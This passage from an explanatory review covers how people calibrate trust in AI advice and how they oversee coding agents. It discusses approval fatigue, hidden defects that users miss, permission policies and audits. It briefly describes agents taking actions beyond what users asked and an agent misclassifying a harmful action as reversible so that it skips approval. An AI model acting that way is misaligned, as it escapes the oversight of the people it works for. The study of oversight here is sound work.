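A warm tone could do more good than harm if the model is usually right and people would otherwise ignore it. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and a user accepts 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If warmth doubles her odds of accepting any answer, as Yazan and colleagues' estimates suggest, those rates rise to 89% and 75%. The table also shows what happens if the warm model gives 7 fewer right answers, about the average loss that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

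| Model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, 90 right | 72 | 6 |
| Warm, 90 right | 80 | 7.5 |
| Warm, 83 right | 74 | 13 |

If the model stays as accurate as before, the user accepts 8 more right answers and 1.5 more wrong ones. That is an improvement unless accepting a wrong answer does more than about five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If the model loses accuracy, the user accepts about 2 more right answers and about 7 more wrong ones. Whether warmth helps therefore depends heavily on how the developer produces it. The starting rates are invented, and neither study measured both the model's accuracy and people's reliance on it as warmth changed.

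Constant hedging, like a general warning, doesn't help people tell which answers are wrong. If Marvin had hedged on every answer in the quiz, players would have scored about zero whether they looked up every answer or relied on every one, because half the answers were wrong. A patient who reads "I'm not sure" before every piece of medical advice may also stop consulting a system that is usually right.

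## Does calibration make sense when nobody can check the answer?

Calibration makes sense only as far as someone can eventually find out whether the system was right. In many decisions, people can check the facts an AI supplies but not its advice about what to do. When an AI carries out a long task by itself, people could in principle check every step but rarely can in practice.

### The hiker at the fork

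*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes a hypothetical hiker who reaches a fork in heavy fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which it is. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures their head.

The hiker was right to trust the tool about the distance, but that doesn't tell us whether the decision was good. The hiker may have cared more about safety than speed, and could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone more experienced. Benk and Sokol argue that research on trust calibration misses such questions because it assumes that somebody knows the right answer, that the standard for judging the AI stays the same, and that the goals and options are already set.

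Benk and Sokol draw on a distinction in decision theory between small and large worlds. In a small world, people can list every possible outcome and know or could find out the probabilities. The hundred invoices are a small world. In a large world, no amount of research will produce a complete list of outcomes. According to Benk and Sokol, Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of rational choice, thought it "ridiculous" to apply that theory to large worlds. They say the framework of Guo and colleagues, which builds on the same theory, works only where the problem is already settled.

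The AI can also change the standard by which a person judges its advice. Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot whether to change careers. It keeps returning to salaries, and by the end she cares more about money than she did at the start. She now thinks its advice is good, though she would have called it poor an hour earlier. She could detect the change in her goals by writing them down beforehand, but that wouldn't show whether the change was for the better.

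Benk and Sokol also point out that trusting an adviser is only one way to handle uncertainty. They use Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's list of eight strategies. The hiker could follow a rule such as "never take an unknown path in fog", take a small step that is easy to reverse, toss a coin, or delegate the decision by relying on the tool. Calibration researchers ask whether the tool deserves to be relied on, but rarely whether delegating was a sensible strategy. Benk and Sokol would like AI to also help people work out their goals and choose a strategy. They did not test such a system, so whether it would improve decisions is unknown.

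### Why a payoff matters

Hullman and colleagues had already made the main opposing argument, that nobody can call people's reliance excessive without saying what counts as a good result. They illustrate it with an imaginary experiment in which participants see forecasts for ten elections and decide whether to vote for their candidate. Participants earn $0.25 each time their candidate wins a simulated election. The experiment's researchers then declare one forecast display the best because it makes people's choices depend most on how close the race is.

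But the participants' votes don't affect the simulation, and they lose nothing by voting. Neither choice is therefore better than the other, so the results can't show that any display improves decisions.

Hullman and colleagues still want researchers to study decisions with unclear goals. They suggest first finding out what people in a real setting value, then using those values as the payoff in an experiment. Until then, they say, researchers can describe what people do but shouldn't call it good or bad. Benk and Sokol reply that this rules out the most interesting decisions.

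The two sides agree more than this exchange suggests. Neither could say that the hiker relied on the tool too much, because nobody has established what the hiker wanted. Benk and Sokol would judge a decision by whether its structure reflected the person's goals and the strategy suited the situation, but this also requires knowing the goals. They concede that many people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful, however sound the reasoning.

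A rough payoff is sometimes enough to make a choice. Suppose the left path saves 40 minutes but raises the chance of a serious fall from 1% to 3%. The saving is worth the extra risk only if a fall is less bad than 40 ÷ 0.02 = 2,000 minutes of walking, or about 33 hours. Most people would rather walk for 33 hours than injure their head, so the right path is better for them even if they can't say exactly how bad an injury would be. However, the calculation compares only the two paths. Waiting for the fog to lift is another option, and Benk and Sokol are right that someone has to think of it before anyone can calculate its value.

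Many decisions mix parts that people can check with parts that they can't.

| Decision | What someone can check | What calibration can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Is this invoice fraudulent? | The answer, after an audit | The whole decision |
| Should a firm enter a new market? | Costs and assumptions now, results years later | The facts behind the advice, and later the forecast |
| Should a court release a defendant? | How often similar defendants reoffend | The estimate of risk, but not how much risk to accept |
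| Should a teacher change careers? | Salaries and the length of training | Individual facts, but not the choice |

For decisions like entering a market, *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) proposes checking the assumptions and evidence behind advice while the outcome is still unknown. If an AI's report lists three months as the wait for an import licence, a manager can check with the licensing office today. The paper also recommends asking whether the criterion for success is right. The proposal is theoretical. Correct facts don't guarantee good advice, but a manager who finds that half the facts are wrong has good reason to reject the rest.

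### Help with the task instead of an answer

Even when an answer can be checked, the user may not have time. Zhang, Liu and Butz (2023), in *Designing AI for Appropriation Will Calibrate Trust*, cite studies in which clinicians and pilots were often unwilling or unable to judge AI outputs case by case. They propose that designers aim first for "appropriation", letting people use a system for their own purposes, including ones the designer never thought of.

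In practice, this usually means offering help along the way instead of a finished answer. Zhang and colleagues describe Elicit, a research tool that answers questions about a scientific paper, such as how many participants the study had, rather than giving the paper a single score for trustworthiness. It links each answer to the passage it came from, and readers can add their own questions and decide which answers matter. A design for pilots points out notable facts about nearby airports throughout a normal flight, so they already have a plan if an emergency arises.

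An AI system's finished recommendation can be accurate and still not help the person using it. In one project that Zhang and colleagues mention, a sales team couldn't use precise predictions about its customers because the sellers' reasoning depended on things the model left out. Social workers who screen reports of child maltreatment may also know about family relationships that don't appear in the data. People can combine such knowledge with separate facts more easily than with a single risk score.

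Zhang and colleagues expect people who work this way to learn a system's weaknesses as a side effect, because they see its mistakes in small pieces. They argue for this but did not test it. Small pieces are quicker to check, but there are more of them, and a reader who trusts every extracted number without opening the paper is no better off than one who trusts a score. A tool that points out notable facts can also mislead by leaving one out, as happened when the breast-screening readers missed unmarked cancers. The pilots wanted recommendations as well as the continuous hints.

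### Trust after an update

A user who has learned exactly when to rely on a system may have to relearn this when the developer changes it. Suppose an update to the invoice AI makes it better with new suppliers and worse with long-standing ones, but it still gets 80 of the 100 invoices right. When it disagrees with a clerk, it is now right in 12 of 20 cases involving long-standing suppliers, down from 18, and in 8 of 10 cases involving new ones, up from 2.

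Ruth keeps to her old rule. She gets 12 right by following the AI on long-standing suppliers and only 2 by keeping her own answers on new ones. With the usual 60, her score falls from 86 to 74. She would now do better by following the AI every time, which would get her 80. The AI's overall accuracy hasn't changed, so she would get no warning from an announcement of that figure.

If Ruth learns the true answers only after a quarterly audit and the developer updates the AI every two months, she will only ever know how an earlier version performed. Her firm could keep a set of invoices with known answers, run each new version on them, and tell the clerks how well it handles invoices from each kind of supplier before they start using it.

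People may also be slow to change their habits after they notice a problem. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, a review of six studies, describes an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people saw an AI make mistakes. Their reliance on it then fell, but by less than their trust ratings. The review recommends interfaces that help users recognize when a system's performance has changed. Only one of the six studies deliberately exposed people to errors, so the evidence for this pattern is thin.

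### Agents that work alone

An AI agent can edit files, run code or send emails, and may take dozens of such actions to finish a task. The user can approve each action, watch and interrupt, or review the result.

Small risks add up over a long task. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each of 100 steps, and doesn't correct its own mistakes, it has only a 37% chance of finishing without one. A user who correctly believes that 99% of the steps are right could still be far too confident in the finished work.

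Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked permission for each action unless users changed the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.

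Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but now do so by watching and stepping in when needed. The Decoder, a news site, reported less favourably that these users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The figures fit both descriptions. Like the switch fraction, they measure what people did, not whether it was right, and an interruption helps only if the agent was going wrong. If experienced users set longer tasks, they also have more time to interrupt each turn, so the rate per minute may not have risen. People who found the agent unreliable had probably also stopped using it before their 750th session.

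The same study hints that trust carries over between model versions. From October 2025 to January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45, without the jumps one would expect if users had reassessed the agent each time Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were gradually building trust, but also that they were attempting harder tasks and that the product was improving.

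Most turns are much shorter, with a median of about 45 seconds. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) points out that tools for overseeing agents generally assume users have the time and motivation to inspect properly, but that people often lack both during such brief, unpredictable waits.

### Approving without noticing

When an AI agent needs a person's approval for every action, the person may approve actions without reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That figure alone doesn't prove users were careless, since most requests were probably harmless.

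A controlled test gave more worrying results. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, told them only that it was a coding study, and replaced one approval request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic was also introducing an automatic check to replace these requests, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly.

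For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permissions they give agents. How closely people checked depended on the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and how much time they had. The researchers warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. An agent that learned from a tired user's approvals would ask for permission less often just when the user had stopped reading the requests.

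Reviewing the finished work has its own problems. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them but contained a hidden defect in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

They fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 attempts (39%). In 79% of the attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done. The share of defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, perhaps through feedback or practice, while their confidence hardly changed.

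People who called themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, while beginners fixed 17%. Experience with agents made no significant difference. This is a reason to doubt that people become good supervisors just by using agents a lot, although 36 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

A visible failure seems to make people more careful, but the effect may not last long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task where the code had failed its checks, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 attempts came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

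### Fewer and better checks

Checking an agent at a few well-chosen points may work better than checking every step or only the end. Suppose a check takes k minutes, an agent has a chance p of making a mistake at each step, and redoing a step takes t minutes. If the user checks after every m steps and finds any mistake, about half of those steps will need redoing on average. The time lost per step is then roughly

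k/m + pmt/2,

which is lowest when m = √(2k/pt). With a one-minute check, a 1% chance of a mistake and half a minute to redo a step, the user should check about every 20 steps. If the check takes four minutes, she should do it every 40.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a fuller model of this kind and tested it with 48 people who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. When the system asked for confirmation at points the model chose, people finished 13.5% faster than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred it. The method saves time if people notice mistakes when asked to look, but it can't help with mistakes they wouldn't recognize or actions nobody can undo.

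Another idea is to let people set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 non-programmers. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on an automatic reviewer, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

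The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the share of unwanted actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower among people with rules than among people who reviewed each action individually. People with rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them during the day. About 60% of the unwanted actions in this group went ahead, nearly all because the user approved them. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risks, but the designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why.

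People may find it easier to judge a plan than individual actions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of its requests to take an action. Plans may need changing more often, so these rates don't show that users judge them better. But users usually know what they want from a task, even when they can't tell what a particular command will do. Reviewing a plan also lets them correct a misunderstood goal, which they wouldn't discover by checking individual actions against that goal. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers already start overseeing an agent while configuring it and planning its work, and continue through later checks.

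### Sampling, audits and limits on delegation

An organization can also check a random sample of outputs thoroughly instead of asking users to glance at all of them. If it checks 100 and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 checks without a mistake.

Sampling can find errors that users have no reason to suspect. The clerk and the invoice AI agree on 70 invoices and are both wrong about 10 of them. If an auditor checked 14 of the 70 at random, she could expect to find 2 of these errors, but she would miss the other 8. Sampling also works only if someone can establish the right answer, so it wouldn't help with the teacher's career.

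Auditing an agent also requires a record of its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that only 20% of the developers it studied logged or audited what their agents did. It recommends letting agents take low-risk actions freely, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some altogether. It also recommends making mistakes reversible, for example by saving checkpoints. A checkpoint makes a less reliable agent safe enough to use under the break-even rule, because wrongly accepting its work does less harm.

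Anthropic's study of agents estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible. If agents asked for approval only for those, users would see one request in every 125 actions and might read it more carefully. Nobody has shown that they would, and the estimate depends on how Claude classified the actions. A harmful action that the agent classified as reversible would go ahead without a request.

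Yan's participants rarely chose "never", so users may not set firm limits on their own. An employer could set them instead. For example, the accounts firm could tell its clerks to ignore the AI on new suppliers. The employer would need results from samples and audits to decide where to set the limits, and new results after each update to decide whether to move them.
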